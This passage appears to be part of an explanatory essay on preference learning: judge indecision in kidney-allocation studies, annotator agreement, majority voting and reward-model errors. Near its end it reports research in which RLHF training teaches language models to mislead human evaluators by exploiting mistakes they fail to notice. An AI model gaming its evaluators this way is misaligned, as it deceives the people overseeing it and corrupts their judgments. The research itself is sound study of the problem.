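A judge's answers alone probably can't settle this dispute, because under all three accounts the judge can't choose, even after one option is slightly improved. But the remedy depends on which account is right. If the problem is ignorance, more information or a better-informed judge would help. If it is vagueness, more precise guidelines would help. If the options are on a par, there may be nothing to fix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. On this view, two annotators could give opposite answers without either being mistaken.

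Giving each answer a range of values instead of one score, and treating overlapping ranges as undecided, can't represent parity either. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* gives a mathematical proof of this.

### Who gets the kidney?

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what people do when they don't have to choose. Online participants read about pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, number of child dependents and drinking habits. Participants read in the instructions that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

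In the first study, 62 people could give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin, and another 60 had to pick a patient. Everyone judged the same 15 pairs of patients. In every pair, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, whom the researchers called the majority patient.

The group with the coin cast 581 votes for majority patients and 74 for minority patients, and chose the coin 275 times. The group without the coin cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients.

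Two obvious ways to handle coin flips both fail to predict what people did when they had to choose a patient. One is to leave the flips out. The other is to count each flip as half a vote for each patient, which would make sense if people chose the coin only when they found the patients equal.

| Method | Votes for the majority patient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count each flip as half a vote each | 718.5 of 930 | 77% |
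| Leave the flips out | 581 of 655 | 89% |
| Make people choose | 751 of 900 | 83% |

McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods (p < 0.01 for each). Their test overstates the certainty because it treats all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15. But on 11 of the 15 questions, people who had to choose favoured the majority patient more strongly than the half votes predicted, so one odd question doesn't explain the failure of half votes.

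The totals also suggest how the people who flipped would have voted. The majority patients received 581 votes and would need 776, or 195 more, to reach 83 percent of 930. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the 275 flips replaced votes for the majority patient.

One question shows this much more clearly. When people could flip a coin, 22 chose one patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patient 64 percent. But the people who had to choose split 54 to 6, which gives that patient 90 percent. This suggests that almost everyone who flipped would have picked the more popular patient if they had been made to choose.

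McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that could produce such a result. Two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most prefer to flip a coin if they can. They presumably see the difference, and may even think it matters a little, but they don't want one drink a week to decide who lives. A system trained on the forced answers would give the kidney to the lighter drinker nearly every time.

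People can choose "flip a coin" for reasons other than indifference, because a lottery is a fair way to allocate a kidney and spares them the responsibility of deciding. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has less reason to want a lottery, so the 71 percent figure may not apply to them. The half-vote rule is still an assumption that designers should check for their own judges.

### Formulas for indecision

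To find out why people chose the coin, McElfresh and colleagues wrote five formulas based on explanations from economics, psychology and philosophy. Each formula gives a score to three responses, choosing A, choosing B and flipping the coin. The probability of the coin is:

P(coin) = exp(S0) / (exp(S0) + exp(SA) + exp(SB))

S0 is the score for the coin, SA for choosing A and SB for choosing B. In the table, uA and uB are how much the participant values each patient, the gap is the absolute difference between them, and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. The formula for SB is the one for SA with the patients swapped.

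| Model | SA | S0 | The coin is likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | uA − uB | λ | The values are close |
| Large difference | uA − uB | 2 × gap − λ | The values are far apart |
| Both undesirable | uA | λ | Both values are low |
| Both desirable | uA | 2 × lower value − λ | Both values are high and close |
| Conflict | A's advantage on its weakest feature | λ | Neither patient is better in every respect |

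The first and third models match B-Pref's rules for near-ties and both-bad pairs. Suppose λ is 1 and the two patients are worth −2 and −5. The small-difference model puts the chance of a coin flip at 12 percent, because the gap is wide, while the both-undesirable model puts it at 95 percent. If the patients are worth 8 and 5 instead, the chance is still 12 percent under the small-difference model but less than 0.1 percent under the both-undesirable model.

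In the second study, the researchers fitted these models to individual people. Each person in two groups of 132 judged 40 random pairs, one group with the coin and one without. The researchers set aside 26 people in the coin group who never flipped it. For each remaining person, they fitted the models to 20 answers and checked the predictions on the other 20.

No model predicted best for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin, the small-difference model was best for 29, the both-desirable model for 22, the large-difference model for 11, the both-undesirable model for 8 and the conflict model for none. A neural network was best for 30 people, but for the typical person it predicted worse than random guessing.

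The winning models won by small margins. The small-difference model gave a typical person's answers an average probability of about 43 percent, compared with 41 percent for the both-undesirable model and 33 percent for guessing among the three responses. Near-ties may also partly explain the both-desirable model's success. Under its formula, the coin scores highest only when the lower value exceeds λ by more than the gap between the two values, so the patients have to be close in value as well as good.

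These results support the view that people are often undecided because the options are close. They give weaker support to the view that people are undecided because both options are bad, but the survey tested this poorly, since few people would call a 60-year-old who drinks an unacceptable patient. The both-undesirable model also came second for 32 people, more often than any other model.

The forced answers were even less informative about people's reasons. The small-difference and large-difference models fitted them equally well, although one assumes that people hesitate when the options are close in value and the other that they hesitate when the options are far apart. Both fitted better than the standard Bradley–Terry formula, but this may only be an effect of scale. In both models, SA minus SB is twice the difference in value, so they can predict more decisive choices when the fitting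 procedure limits how large the values can be.

### Language models rarely flip the coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 of these kidney questions to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Gemini. Each model answered the full set 60 times. The models rarely chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but much less than people did.

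The researchers then replaced the coin option with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording affected some models, but they still rarely took the undecided option, so the coin alone didn't explain the problem.

Even without an undecided option, the models' answers varied less than people's. People chose the less popular patient in about 17 percent of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2 to 6 percent. Repeated answers from one of these models would therefore make a contested choice look much more settled than it is.

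Further training on human answers made models more likely to flip the coin, but they often flipped it in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's other 10 answers. None of the models had expressed indecision before this training. Afterwards, more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip it in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had.

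People in the first kidney study flipped about 30 percent of the time. If the people here did the same, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in about 70 percent of its flips. The trained models may therefore have been only slightly better than chance at spotting indecision. But people differ in when they hesitate, so it is hard to know how much better anyone could do. A simple decision tree predicted the answers about as well as the best of the four language models.

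### Evidence for both sides

The usual formula cannot represent a judge who has strong reasons on both sides. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) presents a model that can. The model assumes that a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, and adds up the evidence for each option separately.

If the two evidence totals add up to less than a threshold, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If there is plenty of evidence but it is almost balanced, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

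Suppose the evidence for A is 0.30 and the evidence for B is 0.25. With both of Flanigan and Si's thresholds set at 0.25, the person is in conflict, because the total of 0.55 is above the first threshold but the difference is 9 percent of the total, which is below the second. If the evidence is 0.07 for A and 0.02 for B, the person is indifferent, because the total of 0.09 is below the first threshold. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats them as the same near-tie.

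Some evidence suggests that people feel this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision in 18 people, 8 of whom showed them on at least two decisions. One participant, asked to choose between 10 more years for a parent and 20 more years for someone with no dependents, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." However, the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any careful speech.

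### What forced answers do to the learned priorities

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to answer while undecided. Each simulated person had five priorities of different importance, and a program tried to learn how important each one was from the person's comparisons. The program assumed that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but they did so only when the person was not undecided.

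When undecided, some simulated people chose at random, some chose the candidate most like themselves, and some chose lexicographically, following the most important priority that clearly favoured one option and ignoring the rest. The program then used its learned weights to pick one of five candidates, and the researchers measured how much value its picks lost, judged by the person's true weights.

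| Choice when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Lexicographically | 1.1% | 17% |
| Most similar to self | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is expressed as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and the worst loss as a share of the largest possible difference. When people resolved their indecision as the formula assumes, the errors in the learned weights were negligible.

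Forced answers distorted the weights quite badly, with errors of 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Lexicographic choosing exaggerated the top priority in 38 of 40 runs. Choosing candidates similar to oneself shifted the weights towards one's own features in 35 of 40 runs. Choosing at random had neither effect.

The average losses were small because most decisions don't depend on exact weights. A program can overrate age somewhat and still pick the right candidate in most groups of five. But the rare decisions that depend on exact weights can be very wrong. Bias was the most harmful way of resolving indecision by both measures. If real judges fall back on something irrelevant when they can't decide, they would do better to guess at random.

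### What an undecided answer reveals

An undecided answer can reveal more about a person's priorities than a forced choice. Suppose a person gives accuracy a weight of w and kindness a weight of 1 − w. Answer A is better by 0.8 on accuracy, and answer B is better by 0.4 on kindness. Ignoring noise, under Flanigan and Si's model with the same thresholds, the person picks B if w is below 0.23, picks A if w is above 0.45, and is in conflict in between. An undecided answer therefore places w between 0.23 and 0.45, while a forced choice shows only whether w is probably above or below one-third.

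In the simulations, using reports of indecision made learning much more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used them got the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a program using forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. A program that threw away the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34.

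Asking simulated people to say whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference to how fast the program learned, so a single "undecided" button was enough. The program also learned nearly as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds itself. Forcing the simulated people to choose worked better only when they were undecided about almost everything.

The gains would probably be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas a tired contractor might press "undecided" to avoid thinking. The program also had the form of the model that generated the answers, and it selected its own questions. Flanigan and Si point out that the benefit may be smaller with random questions.

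An "undecided" button also can't help when a question leaves out what the person cares about. For example, a judge might have to share two goods between two people, one of whom is the judge's relative. The judge mostly wants each person to get one, but slightly prefers the relative. When asked who should get the first good, the judge can't apply the main priority without knowing who gets the second. The same is true when the question is about the second good, so the judge picks the relative both times, and the program learns to give the relative everything. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, separate comparisons can't reveal how much the judge cares about equal shares. The same problem could arise with a chatbot that should joke about all political parties equally, since no single joke shows whether it does.

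### Answers from people with no view

Survey researchers call an answer from someone without an opinion a "non-attitude". Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people gave almost random answers when asked about some political issues months apart. They contrast non-attitudes with constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. One person in the PRISM dataset rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

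Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave clearly different ratings to the same reply. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the three ratings of a stock greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. Another 4 looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These figures don't show that 57 percent of inconsistent answers come from people with no preference. The classification depended largely on the content being rated. An inconsistent rating of a greeting, for example, counted as a non-attitude because greetings give people little to have a preference about. That is a reasonable guess, but the ratings don't confirm it. Someone who uses the scale erratically could still always prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one.

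In the second dataset, PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Most people presumably have a view about sabotaging reactors, so this person may have misunderstood the second request rather than lacked a preference.

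A similar objection applies to the finding that removing the least consistent raters reversed 18.6 percent of majority verdicts on harm, because removing any large group of raters will reverse some close verdicts. The less consistent raters were more lenient, which pure guessing wouldn't easily explain, but their leniency could be a real opinion. The scale may also create part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

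Inconsistent answers don't prove that a judge has no preference, because noise produces them too. A judge who picks the better option 72 percent of the time has a real preference, but when asked the same question twice, will give different answers 40 percent of the time. A judge with no preference would do so 50 percent of the time.

Weaker preferences are even harder to detect. It takes about 200 repetitions of the same pair to distinguish a judge who favours A 60 percent of the time from one who is guessing. If each pair were asked only twice, it would take nearly 5,000 different pairs, because the judge with the weak preference would give the same answer both times for 52 percent of pairs and the guesser for 50 percent.

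Consistent choices don't prove that a judge has a preference. A judge who can't follow either of two proofs but always picks the longer one will give the same answer each time the comparison is repeated.

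## Agreement among judges, accuracy and usefulness

Agreement among judges may not be a sign of good data. Researchers often treat it as one, and ask several people the same question because a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment in which people's answers trained a robot better than a simulator's did when the judges hardly agreed with one another, but worse when they agreed much more.

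### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues trained the simulated Walker robot to stand, walk and run, with 500,000 training steps for each task. At ten points between step 10,000 and step 190,000, they took 200 pairs of clips of the robot's current behaviour and showed each pair to 50 people. These judges could pick either clip or answer "equal" or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label for that pair. The researchers dropped pairs that the majority couldn't judge (never more than 27 of the 200) and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

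For comparison, a second group of robots learned from the simulator's labels, which always marked the clip with the higher score as better. A third group learned directly from the score.

For the first 10,000 steps, the robot had no task. It moved at random and then explored, so its behaviour was mostly unstructured, and the same 200 pairs could be used for all three tasks. People had to compare two flailing movements and say which was the better example of standing, of walking and of running.

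### Fleiss' kappa

Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the observed agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen judges of the same pair of clips gave the same answer. Suppose that 20 of the 50 judges choose clip A, 15 choose B, 10 say "equal" and 5 say "cannot tell". There are 1,225 ways to choose two of the 50 judges, and in 350 of them both judges gave the same answer, so agreement on this pair is 29 percent. P is the average of this figure over all the pairs.

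Pe is the agreement expected if everyone answered at random but used each answer as often as the crowd did. If the crowd's answers are 35 percent A, 35 percent B, 20 percent "equal" and 10 percent "cannot tell", two random answers match 29.5 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.35² + 0.2² + 0.1²). With those shares, two judges would agree 37 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.1 and 61 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.45.

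Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round of feedback to 0.45 in the last. For comparison, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.27 and 0.39 for two collections of judgments on chatbot answers, using a related measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

### Better early, worse late

The table compares the robots trained on the two kinds of labels. The figures are again relative to a robot trained directly on the simulator's score, here for the same number of steps.

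| Stage | Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulator | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to step 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulator | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average from step 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulator | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The 1.01 doesn't mean that the robot could run, because after so little training, a robot that learns directly from the score can presumably barely run either. The human lead on running is also small enough to be due to chance, but the leads on standing and walking are larger.

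These leads didn't last. Averaged over all ten rounds of feedback, the two kinds of labels did about equally well. After the last round, robots trained on human labels were behind on every task, and far behind on standing. They had kept improving, but less than the others, and hardly at all on standing.

To test agreement directly, Metcalf and colleagues also ranked the first-round pairs by how much the judges agreed and trained robots on the 100 with the most agreement, the 100 with the least or a random 100.

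| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task, so agreement is some indication of a label's quality. When the votes are split almost evenly, the majority answer may be little better than a coin flip. But training on the pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than training on a random selection for standing, and much worse results for walking. Perhaps people agree most on pairs in which one clip is obviously better, and a reward model trained only on those pairs doesn't learn about smaller differences.

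More data would probably have sharpened the contrast. Only 173 pairs remained after the "cannot tell" pairs were removed, so the top 100 and bottom 100 shared 27 pairs.

### Why human labels won at first

The design rules out two explanations for the early human lead. The clips were identical, so the crowd didn't have better material to judge. Both reward models also learned without the 27 pairs the crowd couldn't judge, so leaving them out gave the crowd no advantage.

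Metcalf and colleagues attribute this result to ties. The crowd called some pairs equal, while the simulator never did, because two clips almost never have exactly the same score. Ties keep the scores of similar clips close together, which may also explain why, in Lee and colleagues' work, the teacher that called ties outperformed the perfect one on Quadruped. Christiano and colleagues had also noted that ties are informative as long as they aren't too common.

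The other possibility is that the crowd sometimes chose a different clip than the simulator did, and that this helped. People can recognise progress before the score reflects it. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent they trained outscored one that learned from the game's own points.

The published results aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulator's on 71 percent of pairs for standing, 75 percent for walking and 58 percent for running. The simulator's labels included no ties, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, and the mismatches could be mostly ties or mostly opposite choices. A simple test would be to copy the crowd's ties into the simulator's labels and train again. If the robot then did as well as it had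 with the human labels, the ties would be enough to explain the human labels' advantage.

The weak preferences can't have helped directly, because the reward model received only the majority answer. A vote of 26 to 24 gave it the same data as a vote of 50 to 0.

### Why they lost later

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that judging became harder as the robot improved, because good clips differ in ways that people don't see. If so, the late pairs were near-ties to a human eye, which would fit the evidence that people do worse on close pairs. But near-ties should lower agreement and produce more ties, and in this study agreement rose and ties became slightly less common. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues say that the task seems to have become easier during training.

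The standing task is the clearest case against the idea that judges couldn't see the differences between clips. As training went on, people increasingly preferred one clip over the other, and they agreed strongly about which. But over the whole of training, their labels matched the simulator's less often than in the other tasks, and the robot ended up furthest behind. Judges who couldn't see the differences wouldn't have agreed so well. They seem instead to have agreed on something that the score doesn't reward.

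The walking task fits better with the explanation that the crowd couldn't see the differences between options. In the last round, ties were about as common as preferences. The crowd's labels also matched the simulator's less often in the last two rounds, roughly when the robots' results began to diverge.

The crowd's judgements and the simulator's score were also based on different criteria. For walking, the crowd followed instructions written by Christiano and colleagues, which gave priority to movement to the right. The simulator's score combines an upright torso, a minimum height and forward speed, and according to *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025), the reward for speed stops growing once the robot reaches a target. Someone following the instructions would choose a leaning robot over an upright one that was slightly slower, but the score would favour the upright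 one if both were above the target speed. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the robot the crowd had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

The same score also decided which robot had done better, so the simulator's labels had an advantage because they were based on that score. This makes the early lead of the robots trained on human labels more impressive and their later deficit harder to interpret. If people had watched the finished robots without knowing how they were trained, they might have preferred the ones trained on the crowd's labels.

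Two further differences make the late result harder to interpret. After the first round, the crowd-trained and simulator-trained robots behaved differently, so the crowd and the simulator were no longer labelling the same clips. After step 190,000, the robots trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward model with no new feedback, which gave a small error in the reward model plenty of time to affect their behaviour. A late deficit also isn't inevitable. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which used recorded behaviour, crowd labels were competitive with simulator labels in most environments.

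### Can people judge uniformly poor behaviour?

No robot in the first-round clips could do what people were asked to look for, so the clips were about as close as an experiment can get to a set of pairs in which both options are bad. The results contradict the strong form of the belief that people can't judge such behaviour, because their labels were good enough to outperform the simulator's labels by the simulator's own standard.

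They don't contradict the weaker claim that people judge poor behaviour less accurately. Agreement was very low, and the majority gave up on 27 of the 200 pairs. This could be because the behaviour was poor, because the clips were nearly tied, or because a word like "running" is hard to apply to a robot on its back. The study didn't hold the gap in quality between clips constant, so its results can't separate these explanations.

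Each label also combined 50 opinions, while a typical project might collect between one and five. The study didn't train any robot on a single judge's answers, so it doesn't show whether one person's view of two flailing robots would have been useful.

### How many votes it takes

Combining the opinions of poor judges can produce a good judgment. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one-half, and the judges' errors are independent. Then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100 percent as the (odd) number of judges grows.

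The number of judges needed follows from the normal approximation. With n judges, the number of right votes averages np and has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For the majority to be right 95 percent of the time, that average must exceed half the votes by 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| Each judge is right | Gap on the logistic curve | Judges needed for 95% accuracy |
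|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | About 6,800 |
| 55% | 0.20 | About 270 |
| 60% | 0.41 | About 65 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3 |

Halving a small gap between two options roughly quadruples the number of judges needed for a reliable vote. Voting therefore takes few judges on pairs that most people get right anyway and very many on near-ties. Few designers would collect 270 opinions to find out which of two almost identical clips is better.

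A majority vote of about 40 people who are each right 60 percent of the time is as accurate as one person who is right 90 percent of the time. Adding weaker judges to a strong one can lower accuracy. If two people who are each right 60 percent of the time join an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, and all three votes count equally, accuracy falls from 90 to 79 percent.

### What low agreement says about the majority

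The same arithmetic helps to explain how a crowd with a kappa of 0.1 could produce useful labels. Take the simpler case of a forced choice in which each option is the better one half the time. If two independent judges are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and kappa works out as:

κ = (2p − 1)²

A kappa of 0.1 then corresponds to judges who are each right 66 percent of the time, but the majority vote of 50 such judges would be right about 99 percent of the time.

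This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, people might agree unanimously and correctly on a tenth of the pairs and guess on the rest. Kappa would still be 0.1, but the majority would be right only 55 percent of the time. The real first round was probably somewhere in between, since Metcalf and colleagues found moderate agreement on roughly 30 of the pairs. A researcher can therefore infer little about the quality of a majority label from a low kappa without also knowing how the agreement is spread across pairs.

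A high kappa also doesn't show that judges are right, because the formula squares 2p − 1. Judges who are right 84 percent of the time and judges who are wrong 84 percent of the time both have a kappa of about 0.45. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, a study of how people label word meanings, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) concluded that good agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

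Agreement also depends on the question. In *AlignDiff* (2023), three people who compared clips of Walker agreed well about its speed and height, for which they had detailed guidelines, but less well about how human its movement looked. A designer could raise kappa by replacing a vague question about quality with a precise one about speed, but the resulting robot might be fast without moving well.

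### Errors that votes can't cancel

If each judge is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 270 independent judges who are each right 45 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong 95 percent of the time. In the worse of the two pen-turning datasets in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, human answers contradicted the reward 60 percent of the time. If that figure applied to every pair and the judges were independent, the majority of 25 judges would contradict the reward 85 percent of the time.

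Voting can fail even when judges are fairly accurate overall, if they tend to be wrong about the same pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this is normal. People who never speak to each other still see the same evidence, follow the same instructions and share many habits of thought. These common causes make their errors coincide, so their votes aren't independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires.

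Suppose that 80 percent of pairs are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 75 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are misleading, perhaps because the better robot looks clumsy, and each judge is right about them only 25 percent of the time. A single judge is then right on 65 percent of all pairs. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of fewer than 30 judges would be right on 95 percent of pairs. With this mix of pairs, a majority of 9 judges is right on 77 percent and a majority of 29 on almost 80 percent, and no number of judges can raise that above 80 percent. Adding judges makes the majority right more often on the straightforward pairs but wrong more often on the misleading ones.

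Agreement between two judges can't show which pairs are misleading, because they agree equally often on misleading pairs and the rest. Checking a sample of pairs against an outside standard could identify the misleading ones. In *Residual Reward Models*, for example, volunteers mostly preferred a clumsy-looking robot's rival, although their standard may have been better than the outside one.

The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, but none does when judges differ only in taste. Such cases may be common. *Diverging Preferences* examined 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. On about 39 percent of them, judges chose opposite answers and at least one judge had more than a slight preference.

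### Accurate labels and a closed drawer

Labels can fail to teach the task even when they are correct and the judges agree on them. The two people who judged the drawer attempts in *Goodhart in the Planner* were almost always right on the pairs they decided, and they agreed on all 73 pairs that both decided.

The robot used the resulting reward model to plan. At each step, a program tried out 256 slightly different sequences of actions in a simulator, scored them with the reward model and carried out their weighted average. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the weights were nearly equal, but in none of 20 when the program strongly favoured the highest-scoring sequences. Planning with the true reward improved the robot's performance, so the fault lay in the reward model.

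The judges had compared whole attempts that varied widely in quality, but the planner had to choose among small variations on a single plan. A reward model can rank the attempts correctly and still rank those variations badly. A search for the highest score will then find the sequences that the reward model overrates most.

Less accurate labels sometimes produced better results. With 500 labels from a simulated judge that matched the true ranking on only 86 to 88 percent of pairs, the robot failed to open the drawer in 9 of 20 runs. With 500 human labels, it failed every time, as it had with 300. With 2,000 simulated labels, strongly favouring the top-scoring sequences no longer harmed performance on the drawer task, but it still ruined performance on another task, sliding a plate.

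## What a mistaken comparison costs the learner

A wrong answer about two nearly equal options does little harm, because the option it favours is almost as good as the other. If a system simply adopts whichever option the judge picks, its average loss on a comparison is the gap multiplied by the chance of a mistake. Under the logistic curve, that works out as:

expected loss = gap / (1 + exp(gap))

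| Gap | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no right answer) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 |
| 1.28 | 21.8% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The loss is greatest at a gap of about 1.28, where the options differ enough to matter and the judge still makes mistakes fairly often. If gaps of every size were equally common, pairs with a gap below 0.5 would produce 32 percent of all mistakes but only 6 percent of the total loss.

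Lapses don't follow this pattern. If 10 percent of answers are random, the expected loss is 0.28 at a gap of 5 and 0.5 at a gap of 10, and it keeps growing as the gap widens.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the link between gaps and losses to trained reward models. Its upper limit on regret, the value lost by acting on the learned scores, is tighter when more of the preferences in the data are clear.

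The calculation is only a rough guide to training, because a reward model also generalizes from each answer to similar options that the judge never saw. In B-Pref, Bradley–Terry errors, which are concentrated on close pairs, harmed the Quadruped robot's training about as much as random reversals did. This suggests that such errors can still do damage when a learner has only 2,000 answers.

### What mistakes reveal

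Mistakes can also help a learner, because their frequency shows how large the gap in value is between two options. Suppose a judge picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 95 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gaps are about 1 and 3. If the judge never made mistakes, the learner could work out the order of the options but not the size of the gaps.

The differences in value between options matter when a system has to take risks. If C is worth 0, B is worth 3 and A is worth 4, then getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, which is worth 2 on average. If B were worth only 1, the gamble would be better. A perfect judge would rank A, B and C in the same order in both cases.

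Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. Their proof assumes unlimited data and noise that follows the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly. They warn that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how far apart two options are in reward.

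In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) reach a related result about decisions made with incomplete information. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises expected loss will treat any patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c.

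If the tests always settled the question, every doctor would treat the same patients, and an observer could learn nothing about c. The observer can learn about c from uncertain cases. For example, a doctor who treats at a probability of 30 percent but not at 25 percent has a c between the two. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Laidlaw and Russell's theorem implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

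The observer learns most from patients for whom treating and not treating have nearly the same expected loss. The two are equal when the probability is exactly c. If half as many patients have a probability near c, the observer needs twice as many decisions.

However, this doctor is unsure of the facts but applies a consistent rule rather than making random mistakes, so the theorem shows the value of close cases more than the value of errors. It also requires the observer to know how likely a heart attack is given what the doctor saw. Laidlaw and Russell show that, under further conditions, an observer can still learn c from a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, the number of decisions their theorem requires grows much faster as the estimate becomes more precise.

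Errors in the ordinary sense are the subject of Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with known faults, such as optimism or short-sightedness, and had a program infer what each person valued from their behaviour. In 20 small artificial worlds, every type of fault except one could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, provided it was present to the right degree and the program knew about it. (The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.)

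In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four sets of preferences tested, so the program learned almost nothing about which set they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the program about half the information it needed to identify their preferences with certainty.

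The advantage disappears if the program has the wrong model of the person's fault. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematically irrational people as rational people with random noise, the usual assumption, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Giving the program the type of fault but not its degree was often enough to avoid this. The people were simulated, and the program learned from their actions, not from comparisons between options, so the size of the effect may not be the same for human judges.

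A designer who treats mistakes as information therefore needs a fairly good account of why judges make them.

### Differences the judge can't see

The expected loss at a near-tie is small only if the options are as close as they look. Suppose a judge notices only a tenth of any difference in quality. The judge makes mistakes as though the gap were a tenth of its real size, but the learner loses the whole gap each time. The expected loss then peaks at 2.8 instead of 0.28, when the options are really 12.8 apart. For example, two programs might look equally tidy to such a judge even though one occasionally deletes the user's files.

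Training can make this worse by rewarding mistakes the judge fails to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with 45 human evaluators. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

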